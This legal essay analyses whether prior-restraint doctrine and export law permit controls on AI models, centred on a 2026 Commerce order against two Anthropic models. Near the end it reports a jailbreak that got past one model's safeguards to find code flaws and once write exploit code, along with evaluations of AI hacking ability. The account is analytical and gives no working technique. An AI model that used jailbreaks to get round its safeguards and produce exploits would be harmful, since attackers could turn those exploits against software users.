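Licensing schemes tend to fail for one of two reasons, and the first is a lack of definite standards. *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) concerned an Ohio city whose mayor could refuse permits for newspaper racks on public property. The Supreme Court held that a city may not make speech depend on an official's "boundless discretion", even where it could ban that manner of speech entirely. Treating the discretionary permit as worse than the ban makes sense, because a mayor who bans all racks cannot favour a friendly newspaper.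 Fletcher and colleagues found the same fault in the encryption rules and explained that a promise to act in good faith does not cure it, because publishers who know that an official could refuse them may censor themselves even if the official never does.

The second fault is a lack of procedural safeguards. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. The state convicted Ronald Freedman of showing a film without submitting it, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland set no time limit for the board's decisions. In the only reported appeal with any indication of timing, the distributor waited four months for a first court ruling and six for a final one.

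The U.S. Supreme Court required three safeguards:

1. The censor has to prove that the film is expression the Constitution does not protect.
2. Any restraint before a court rules must only preserve the existing situation, and for the shortest period a sound procedure allows. In practice the censor must "within a specified brief period" grant the licence or go to court, as Encyclopedia.com's *Freedman v. Maryland* explains.
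3. A court has to reach a final decision promptly.

Courts have taken the last requirement literally. A court rule accompanying Chicago's film ordinance required a hearing within five days of the exhibitor's answer, but in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the procedure down because nothing guaranteed a prompt decision after the hearing.

Good procedure does not make every licence lawful. Brennan, who wrote *Freedman*, explained in the Pentagon Papers case that its rules for temporary restraints are justified because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. A board that licensed newspapers would be unconstitutional even if it decided within 48 hours and offered prompt review by a judge. But Mark and Scher note that content-neutral rules on the time, place and manner of speech do not need the *Freedman* safeguards. A city can refuse a permit for a rally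 in a park without going to court, though it still needs definite standards. The safeguards required of a licence for AI models therefore depend largely on whether a judge thinks it is more like a film board's licence or a park permit.

### The government's best replies

Government lawyers can argue that a model is not a newspaper. Black wanted a free press so that it could expose deception by officials, and Near used his paper to accuse officials of corruption. Publishing model weights does neither. The law also allows many advance orders outside the press. White listed some of them, including orders against unfair business practices and injunctions against copying someone else's book. The Second Circuit applied only intermediate scrutiny when it upheld the injunction against Eric Corley's DVD code.

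This reply is strong for weights that people only run, but weak for research papers. Even Warren accepted that an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works was speech, and that the government needed an exceptional reason to stop its publication.

The government can also point out that nobody can take back weights once they are published. That was also true of the Pentagon Papers, but weights remain a working tool that people can use for years, while information about a troop movement soon goes out of date. This does not show that the harm is likely, however, and Stewart required near certainty as well as irreparable damage.

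The government's third reply concerns people who have agreed to keep secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised in writing to submit anything he wrote about the agency for clearance, but in 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring him to submit future writings and gave the government his profits from the book, even though the government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed no classified intelligence.

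*Snepp* would help the government against an engineer who accepts a security clearance to test models on classified material, or a company that signs a contract to train a model on secret data. It would not help much against a developer that used its own money and public data, because that developer has promised the government nothing. Courts do not always keep to this distinction. Morland and his editors had signed no secrecy agreements, but when Warren refused to treat the Los Alamos reports as public, he relied on *Alfred A. Knopf v. Colby*, a case about a book by two former officials who had signed such agreements.

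### Four controls on AI models

An order to stop serving a hosted model, like the one in June 2026, closes a service, and the developer may have little expression of its own at stake. The model's users have more expression at stake, as both readers and writers, and nobody has accused them of wrongdoing. The order also stops text before anyone knows what it will contain, as the Minnesota injunction stopped future issues of *The Saturday Press*.

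The government could answer with *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent New York from closing a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The owner could sell the same books somewhere else, and a model's users can take their questions to a competitor. But New York had no objection to the books. If officials shut down a model because of the information in its answers, the users' claim is much closer to Near's, and it is stronger still if no comparable model remains available.

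Requiring a licence to publish weights restrains the developer and, indirectly, the people who would study the model or write with it. *Lakewood* suggests that the developer could have a prior restraint claim even if a court holds that weights are not speech. A newspaper rack is a metal box, but the Court worried about permits for racks because a mayor could use them to punish a newspaper. An official who can refuse to license a model could likewise punish its developer for the model's politics and cite national security as the reason. This is a good argument for requiring definite licensing standards whether or not a court treats weights as speech.

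Mark and Scher classify such a licence as an "administrative prior restraint" and expect courts to allow it if it has proper safeguards. They reason that safety tests look for dangerous conduct, such as scheming or help with weapons, and are not meant to censor opinions. They acknowledge the objection that developers understand training poorly, so a model altered to pass a safety test may also end up with different political leanings. Delay would matter here too, because a new model could lose much of its value in the four months that the Maryland distributor waited for a first ruling.

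A ban on publishing a training method directly restrains researchers and everyone who wants to read their work. It is a prior restraint, of the kind the justices considered in 1971, if it is a court order or a requirement to get clearance before publishing. If Congress instead makes publication a crime, the ban threatens punishment afterwards, and the government does not have to meet Stewart's test. Mark and Scher add that classifying research restrains nobody until the government enforces the classification.

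*The Progressive* is the government's best precedent for such an order, but the comparison is not very close. By 1979 it was well known what a hydrogen bomb could do. A training method does harm only if a rival reads the paper, gets the chips and data, trains a dangerous model and then uses it or lets someone else use it. It is hard to call damage at the end of that chain direct or immediate. Mark and Scher, who favour classifying some AI research, concede that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. Warren also thought voters did not need the details of bomb design, whereas other scientists have a legitimate need for the details of a training method, because they cannot check or improve it without them.

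A cap on training is the hardest of the four to describe as a prior restraint. A company training a model is not yet communicating with anyone, and a fixed limit on computing power gives officials no discretion to choose among speakers. Developers could argue that the cap prevents the speech a larger model would have helped people produce. A limit on the size of printing presses would have a similar effect, and a court would probably review both as burdens on a tool for speech.

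Mark and Scher think that if the First Amendment protects AI, halting development outright would be closer to a classic prior restraint than licensing it would. *Lakewood* suggests the opposite for a neutral cap, because the Court was more suspicious of an official's power to grant exceptions than of a ban that applied to everyone. If Congress let the Commerce Department waive the cap for chosen companies, it would be creating a licence and would need to specify who qualifies.

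## How much proof of danger courts require

The government has to justify any control on an AI model by a danger that lies mostly in the future. A judge can require officials to prove that the harm will happen or can accept a reasonable prediction that it will. In practice, this choice determines how much the judge defers to the government, and it can matter more than the level of scrutiny.

### Teaching law to terrorist groups

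Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign group that the Secretary of State has listed as a terrorist organisation. Support includes training and expert advice as well as money and weapons. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) was fighting the Turkish government, and the Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights group, wanted to teach it how to settle disputes peacefully under international law and petition the United Nations. Other plaintiffs wanted to help the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka negotiate for peace. The plaintiffs sued in 1998, before prosecutors had charged any of them.

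In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the plaintiffs. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the milder *O'Brien* test and applied a "more demanding standard" without calling it strict scrutiny. In 2015, the Court listed the case among the rare ones in which a speech restriction had survived strict scrutiny.

Both sides agreed that fighting terrorism was an interest of the highest order, but they disagreed about whether a ban on peaceful advice served it. Roberts reasoned that outside help frees a group's own resources for violence and makes the group look legitimate, which helps it recruit and raise money. He said such help could also strain relations with allies such as Turkey. He added that the PKK might open negotiations only to buy time for new attacks, or use the training it received to obtain relief money and spend it on weapons.

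The government's evidence for this was thin. The government relied on a finding by Congress that these groups are so tainted by crime that any contribution helps them commit more, and on a State Department official's sworn statement agreeing. It did not show that teaching these groups international law had ever contributed to an attack. Roberts thought it would be dangerous to require such proof, because information about the groups is hard to get and officials often have to rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". He said the Court was deferring to the government's view of the facts, not to its reading of the First Amendment.

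Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, wanted specific evidence "rather than general assertion", according to EBSCO's summary of the case. He doubted that a group could use lessons on petitioning the United Nations to support violence the way it could use money. He also pointed out that the argument about legitimacy has no obvious limit, since independent praise makes a group look legitimate too. A FindLaw commentary also criticizes the government's claim for lacking empirical support. Breyer had the stronger argument about evidence, but Roberts's approach is the law.

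Roberts did limit the holding. He said the Court was not deciding that every future use of the statute against speech would be lawful (Faegre Drinker, 2010). Nor was it suggesting that Congress could ban independent advocacy, even if it helped a terrorist group, or extend the same ban to support for domestic organisations. Those limits would help the developer of an open-weight model, who publishes it for anyone to use without coordinating with them. They would help the developer of a hosted model less, because that developer has an account for each user and keeps serving them. But the material support law covers named groups, whereas the June 2026 order covered all foreign nationals, including the large majority who do not work for a hostile army.

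### TikTok and a harm that had not happened

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would bar American companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. About 170 million Americans used the app. The government feared that China would use data about them to track federal employees, prepare blackmail and spy on companies. It also feared that China would secretly manipulate what users saw.

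The Supreme Court heard *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) on January 10 and unanimously upheld the law a week later. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They found the law content-neutral because the concern about data was unrelated to what people said on the app, so they applied intermediate scrutiny.

TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to get such information. The Court replied that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions. The government only had to show that its fear was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had never used ByteDance in this way. That evidence included Chinese laws requiring companies to help the intelligence services, China's long record of collecting data on Americans, and the failure of lengthy negotiations over a security agreement.

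TikTok also proposed milder measures, such as disclosure rules and limits on sharing data, but the Court did not require them under intermediate scrutiny. It distinguished a Massachusetts case about protests outside abortion clinics, in which the state had not considered milder measures that other places had used successfully.

In the TikTok case, the Court did not say which test applies when Congress acts for both content-neutral and content-based reasons, because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law over concerns about data collection alone. It called its holding narrow and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, seriously doubted that the law was content-neutral but voted to uphold it, partly because officials had spent years exploring alternatives. The appeals court had upheld the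 same law while assuming that strict scrutiny applied, so TikTok might well have lost under that test too.

An AI developer could distinguish the TikTok case in two ways. First, TikTok collected data every time someone used it, so its ordinary operation created the danger, whereas most people who use a capable model are not attacking anything. Second, Congress passed the TikTok law by large majorities in both chambers after a House report, while the June order was a letter from a Cabinet department. Under *Humanitarian Law Project*, courts also give weight to the executive's view of the facts, but a judge reviewing the June order would have less of a record to defer to.

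### Evidence that only the judge can see

The government sometimes says its best evidence is secret. It gave the courts classified material in the TikTok case, but the Supreme Court decided on the public record alone. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this, because a party normally gets a chance to show that the evidence against it is untrue.

The Ninth Circuit relied on secret evidence in *Twitter v. Garland* (2023). Twitter had sued in 2014 for the right to publish the exact number of surveillance demands it had received, including national security letters, which the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. The government allowed companies to report only broad ranges and said the exact figures were classified. The appeals court agreed with Twitter that the restriction was content-based and applied strict scrutiny, but ruled for the government. After reading classified statements from officials,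 the judges accepted that exact figures could show foreign adversaries which services the government was watching. They also held that Twitter's lawyer had no right to see the classified material, even though he had a security clearance.

This makes strict scrutiny much less strict, because the challenger can't test the evidence that decides the case. The risk of error would be greater in a dispute over an AI model. If officials showed a judge classified evidence that a model could break into a certain kind of network, the judge might have no way to tell that three other models could do the same. The developer would know this, but wouldn't know to raise it without having seen the evidence.

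A developer that trains a model on its own computers could still argue that *Twitter* does not apply to it, because it has not learned anything from the government. Twitter knew the figures only because the government had served it with the demands, and the court relied on this when it excused the government from the *Freedman* safeguards for licensing schemes.

### When the Court insisted on proof

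A year after *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court demanded much stronger proof in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, and asked the Court to defer to the legislature's prediction. The Court refused because, under strict scrutiny, the state bore the risk of uncertainty and "ambiguous proof will not suffice."

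The psychological studies that California relied on found small effects, and the state's own expert had found effects of about the same size from Bugs Bunny cartoons. California did not restrict cartoons, which the Court took as a sign that the state might simply dislike the games. The Court also said that a government "does not have a compelling interest in each marginal percentage point" of progress towards its goal.

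The Court probably required more proof in *Brown* than in *Humanitarian Law Project* mostly because *Brown* involved video game sales to children, while the other case involved support for foreign terrorists. A rule on AI models could resemble either. An order that cites Chinese military intelligence is more likely to receive the deference that Chief Justice Roberts gave the government in *Humanitarian Law Project*. A rule meant to stop American teenagers from hacking their schools is closer to the video game law, even if it covers the same model. The government therefore has a strong incentive to describe a model's danger as a foreign threat.

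### How far ahead Mythos was

Public tests of hacking ability give a court more evidence than the Supreme Court had in *Humanitarian Law Project*. On June 11, 2026, the day before the Commerce Department's order, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April. The review separates two skills an attacker needs, first finding a flaw in a program and then writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do damage.

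Epoch combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos 5, one of the two models in the June order, was modestly better than the preview. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also found that the preview improved on earlier models, especially in attacks that take many steps.

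The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview to look for flaws, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model was mostly better at judging which ones were real and serious.

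These findings partly support Anthropic's argument in June that other public models could find the flaws that had alarmed officials. The argument was plausible for finding flaws but much less so for exploiting them. The government could also quote Anthropic, which had advertised "a leap in these cyber skills" in April. A court that followed *TikTok* would almost certainly accept this evidence as substantial evidence of danger. A court that followed *Brown* might object that the tests measure ability and that nobody had yet shown an increase in successful attacks. Epoch predicted such an increase only if the ability became widely available and companies did not fix flaws much faster.

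### How long the lead lasts

A restriction on one model does less good if attackers can soon download another that is just as capable. The nonprofit Lyptus Research estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. That October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch's estimate of six to seven months. The newest result, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), came in December and concerns a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot, had released the weights a month earlier.

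| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026, combined index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
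| AISI, December 2026, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | about 5 months |

The lag is an average, so it is weak evidence of whether rivals will match a particular jump. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's advance. That month the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was not able to run arbitrary code on the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

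Five months later its successor matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. The comparison does not show that the two are equal at writing exploits. Simulated networks are also easier targets than real ones. AISI's July tests, for example, had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But a judge who read only the July results would have thought Mythos much harder to replace than it turned out to be.

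### What a six-month ban achieves

Suppose the government bars foreigners from using a hosted model in June, and rivals will offer an equally capable one in December. The ban can only delay foreign intelligence services from getting that capability. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools without safeguards.

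The value of the delay depends on who keeps access. Say the model can exploit 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders using it can fix 800 of them by December. Attackers who get an equally capable model in December will find only 200. If the order leads the developer to switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June, defenders lose it too and may fix only 300 flaws with older tools, leaving 700 for attackers. If a competitor already sells a model that can exploit 900 of the flaws, the ban keeps only 100 out of attackers' reach, even in June.

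The six-month estimate is itself uncertain, because researchers measured the lag while the leading closed models were mostly on sale, and rivals can train their own models on the answers those models give. If foreign laboratories depend on this, cutting off their access would lengthen the lag and make the ban more useful than a six-month lag would imply. The government would need some evidence of that, which it may well have.

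If the First Amendment does not apply, a six-month delay is clearly enough to justify a control, and courts would probably uphold even a ban that stopped very little.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the ban must serve the government's interest better than no ban would, and fixing 800 flaws before attackers can use them would meet that requirement. The ban also must not burden much more speech than necessary, which is harder to show. A ban that exempts defenders and ends in December has a good chance of passing. An indefinite ban is much harder to justify after December, because it would still burden users even though attackers could download an equal model. The developer could also argue that it should be allowed to block hacking requests and keep serving everyone else. *TikTok* makes that argument difficult unless the developer can show that such screening already works on comparable models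 and that officials ignored it.

Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that screening would not work nearly as well as the ban, so the court would need evidence on how easily users can get around the model's safeguards. If a competing model is available and the ban therefore protects only 100 flaws, the developer could cite *Brown* to argue that so marginal a gain does not justify the ban. A judge who followed *Humanitarian Law Project* might instead accept an official's prediction that those 100 included the ones that mattered most. The ban would be hardest to defend under the test Justice Stewart proposed in the Pentagon Papers case, because it is hard to say that releasing a model will "surely" cause irreparable damage when a similar one will be available in six months and has not yet caused any.

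### Leaving equal models uncontrolled

In June 2026, the security newsletter Risky Business argued that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute over Mythos pointless (*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). The evidence for this has grown since. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. By October, two newer closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had scored 171 on Epoch's hacking index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

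Lawyers call a rule underinclusive if it leaves out things that cause the same harm. In 1979 the Supreme Court struck down a West Virginia law that stopped newspapers, but not broadcasters, from naming young people accused of crimes. The law could hardly protect their privacy if broadcasters could still name them. A developer could make a similar argument against an order that restricts only one of several equally capable models.

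The government usually replies that it may deal with one danger at a time. The Court accepted this in *TikTok*, where the company complained that other apps could collect just as much data. The justices quoted *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), where the Court had said that the First Amendment has "no freestanding underinclusiveness limitation". That case applied strict scrutiny to a rule against judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, so the government can make the same reply at every level of scrutiny. But the Court also warned in *Williams-Yulee* that gaps in a rule can show that it does not really advance its purpose.

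The reply works better for data than for hacking. If the government stops one app from sending data to China, China gets less data, whatever other apps do. But an attacker needs only one capable model, so restricting one of three equally capable models achieves almost nothing until the government restricts the other two.

The government could answer that the models are not equally capable, which was a fair point about writing exploits in June 2026. It could also say that it started with the most capable model and would get to the others. A court could reasonably give it some time to do so, since Commerce has to investigate each model before it can justify a letter. That explanation would become less convincing if a year passed and the order still covered only one company.

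The reason other models are uncontrolled also matters. The United States cannot recall a Chinese model that people around the world have already downloaded, so leaving it uncontrolled does not suggest bad faith, although the model's availability reduces what an order against an American model can achieve. But the government could restrict an equally capable American model with a second letter. If officials leave that model alone and restrict only a company that has publicly quarrelled with them, as Anthropic had, a judge has good reason to ask whether security was the real motive.

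## When use of a model counts as an export

Congress has authorised the Commerce Department to license exports, so proof that a model is dangerous does not by itself give the department power over it. The department's June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was lawful only if Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses one of its models. Commerce withdrew the order before any court decided whether such use is an export, and the export statute gives judges few ways to decide the issue.

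### The 2025 rule on weights

The first export control written for AI models applied to model files but not to users. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule set new limits on chips and added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of certain closed models. The bureau feared that more capable models would help with weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

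The entry applied to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A developer needed authorisation to send these weights to a broad set of countries. An exception let companies based in the United States and some allied countries export them anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo.

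Open-weight models fell outside the entry because the EAR do not cover published technology, as National Law Review explains. The bureau also left them out because it judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. The essay adds that the First Amendment constrains the licensing of such weights, though it overstates the case law in claiming that courts have consistently protected code.

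The bureau also tied the threshold to the best published model. If that model had taken 4 × 10^26 operations to train, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would have needed no licence, since a foreign army could download something at least as large. Anyone could also have trained a published model further with up to 10^26 operations, a quarter of the leading model's total, before the entry applied. A developer would have had little basis to complain that the rule guarded abilities already freely available. The rule also avoided most of the First Amendment problem, because it mainly burdened companies that did not want to publish their weights.

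On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). When Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, it could hardly rely on a rule it had said it would rescind, and the entry would not have covered a foreigner typing a question into a hosted model.

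### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

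Three days later, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, including deemed exports, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the requirement covered sending a model abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

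Lutnick claimed two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other, in the EAR, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick asserted that risk but did not explain how those services would get or use the models.

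The order was a letter from a Cabinet department, not an executive order. This can matter in court, because the main statute for challenging federal agencies does not apply to the President. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI on June 2, but it only set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show models to the government before release.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

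On June 18, six days after Anthropic became subject to a licence requirement, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, what evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, and what criteria Commerce would use to grant a licence.

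Lutnick partly lifted the order on June 26. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not extend to Fable. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the rest of the order, and both models were available again the next day. He cited the bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that the department "reserves the right" to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

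### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Both sides agree that someone reported one for Fable, but they disagree about how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated it. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks described the result as "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. On this account, the order was a last resort against a company that put its product before safety.

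Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak.

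By June 30 Anthropic had studied the report, which came from researchers at Amazon, and disclosed that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had not mentioned this on June 12. But every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

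Anthropic's account is more detailed and easier to check, because anyone with the Amazon report could give the same task to the same models. But Anthropic is an interested party, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic reports that the center tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since a strong safeguard can still have a flaw, but a judge would want to see the center's analysis.

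### Whether a prompt and a reply release anything

Export controls on a hosted model could apply to its weights, to anyone's use of it, or to particular answers, as Rozenshtein points out. These readings give different results for the same events:

| Event | Is it an export if only weights are controlled? | If any use is? | If only certain answers are? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French engineer on a work visa handles Fable's weights in San Francisco | Yes | Yes | No |
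| A Canadian programmer in Toronto asks Fable to tidy up a contract | No | Yes | No |
| The same programmer gets instructions for building controlled hacking software | No | Yes | Yes |
| An American in Ohio gets the same instructions | No | No | No |

Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves, and Anthropic understood this to cover any use by a foreigner. That is the broadest reading and the hardest to reconcile with the regulations. The deemed-export rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Fable's users receive only its answers, not the weights or the source code. According to Harvard Law Review, the bureau wrote in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release.

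The bureau had also told companies, in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the vote as a sign that the bureau did not already have that power. The vote is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because one chamber's view in 2026 shows little about what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.

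The government's most promising response is to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If a rival can copy what a model can do by collecting enough answers, the government could argue that giving access to the model amounts to releasing it.

The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it. Harvard Law Review reasons that access to a model likewise should not count as a release just because the model might be distilled. The government could reply that distillation works better than reverse engineering. But distillation takes a great many questions, so that reply could justify a control on bulk use without justifying one on a programmer in Toronto who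 asks ten questions.

The exclusion for object code helps Anthropic only with people inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For users abroad, Anthropic would have to argue that the model stayed on its servers and only text crossed the border.

The government has a stronger case when Anthropic's foreign employees handle the weights. Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein both treat weights as technology, so giving an engineer on a visa access to them would be a deemed export. This is still uncertain, because the EAR defines technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never named that item. Rozenshtein adds that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

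Harvard Law Review calls the exclusion for published software a "plausible out" for Anthropic, since hundreds of millions of people could use Fable. This seems optimistic, because the exclusion is for things that people can obtain and pass on freely, and nobody outside Anthropic could obtain Fable's weights. An open-weight developer would have a much better claim to it. Mythos was not widely available even to use, since Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations.

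The order was also much broader than the danger it named. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the order covered everyone who was not American or a lawful permanent resident, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, although it accepts that Mythos's reported hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for concern. The government could answer that a Chinese agency could easily use an account opened in Toronto. That would justify checks on suspicious accounts everywhere, but requiring a licence for everyone the order covered is harder to defend.

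*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents an export lawyer's case for the government. The lawyer argues that export controls have long covered intangible technology, and that a dual-use model is the kind of thing they exist for. If officials think a jailbreak has given foreigners access to dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and argue about the details later. This is a reasonable way to use a power that Commerce clearly has, but it does not show that the power extends to hosted models.

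### Treating answers as technology

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. The EAR control information that is necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. If a model writes out that information for a foreign user, the answer itself could be controlled technology. This theory avoids the difficulty about release, because the user plainly receives the answer.

This theory fits the regulations better, but not the June order. Lutnick required a license for whole models and did not identify any class of answers or any controlled item that answers would help to build. Harvard Law Review adds that a ban on access stops answers that do not yet exist. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters let through so many controlled answers that only a complete ban would stop them, and the two accounts of the jailbreak conflict on that point.

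The narrower theory also makes the First Amendment problem worse. A rule that requires a licence for any foreign use of a model applies whether the user wants a poem or a virus, so a court could easily find it content-neutral. If officials instead control answers because of what the answers teach a reader, they have to examine the content of each one, and the rule looks content-based. The narrower theory has the best support in the regulations, but it would probably lead to stricter scrutiny. The government could reduce this problem by controlling only code that attacks a machine directly, since such code can do harm even if no one learns from it.

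### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued in federal court in Washington. Legion makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. It is an American company, but some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not regain the competitive position it lost during the shutdown. Anthropic did not join the suit.

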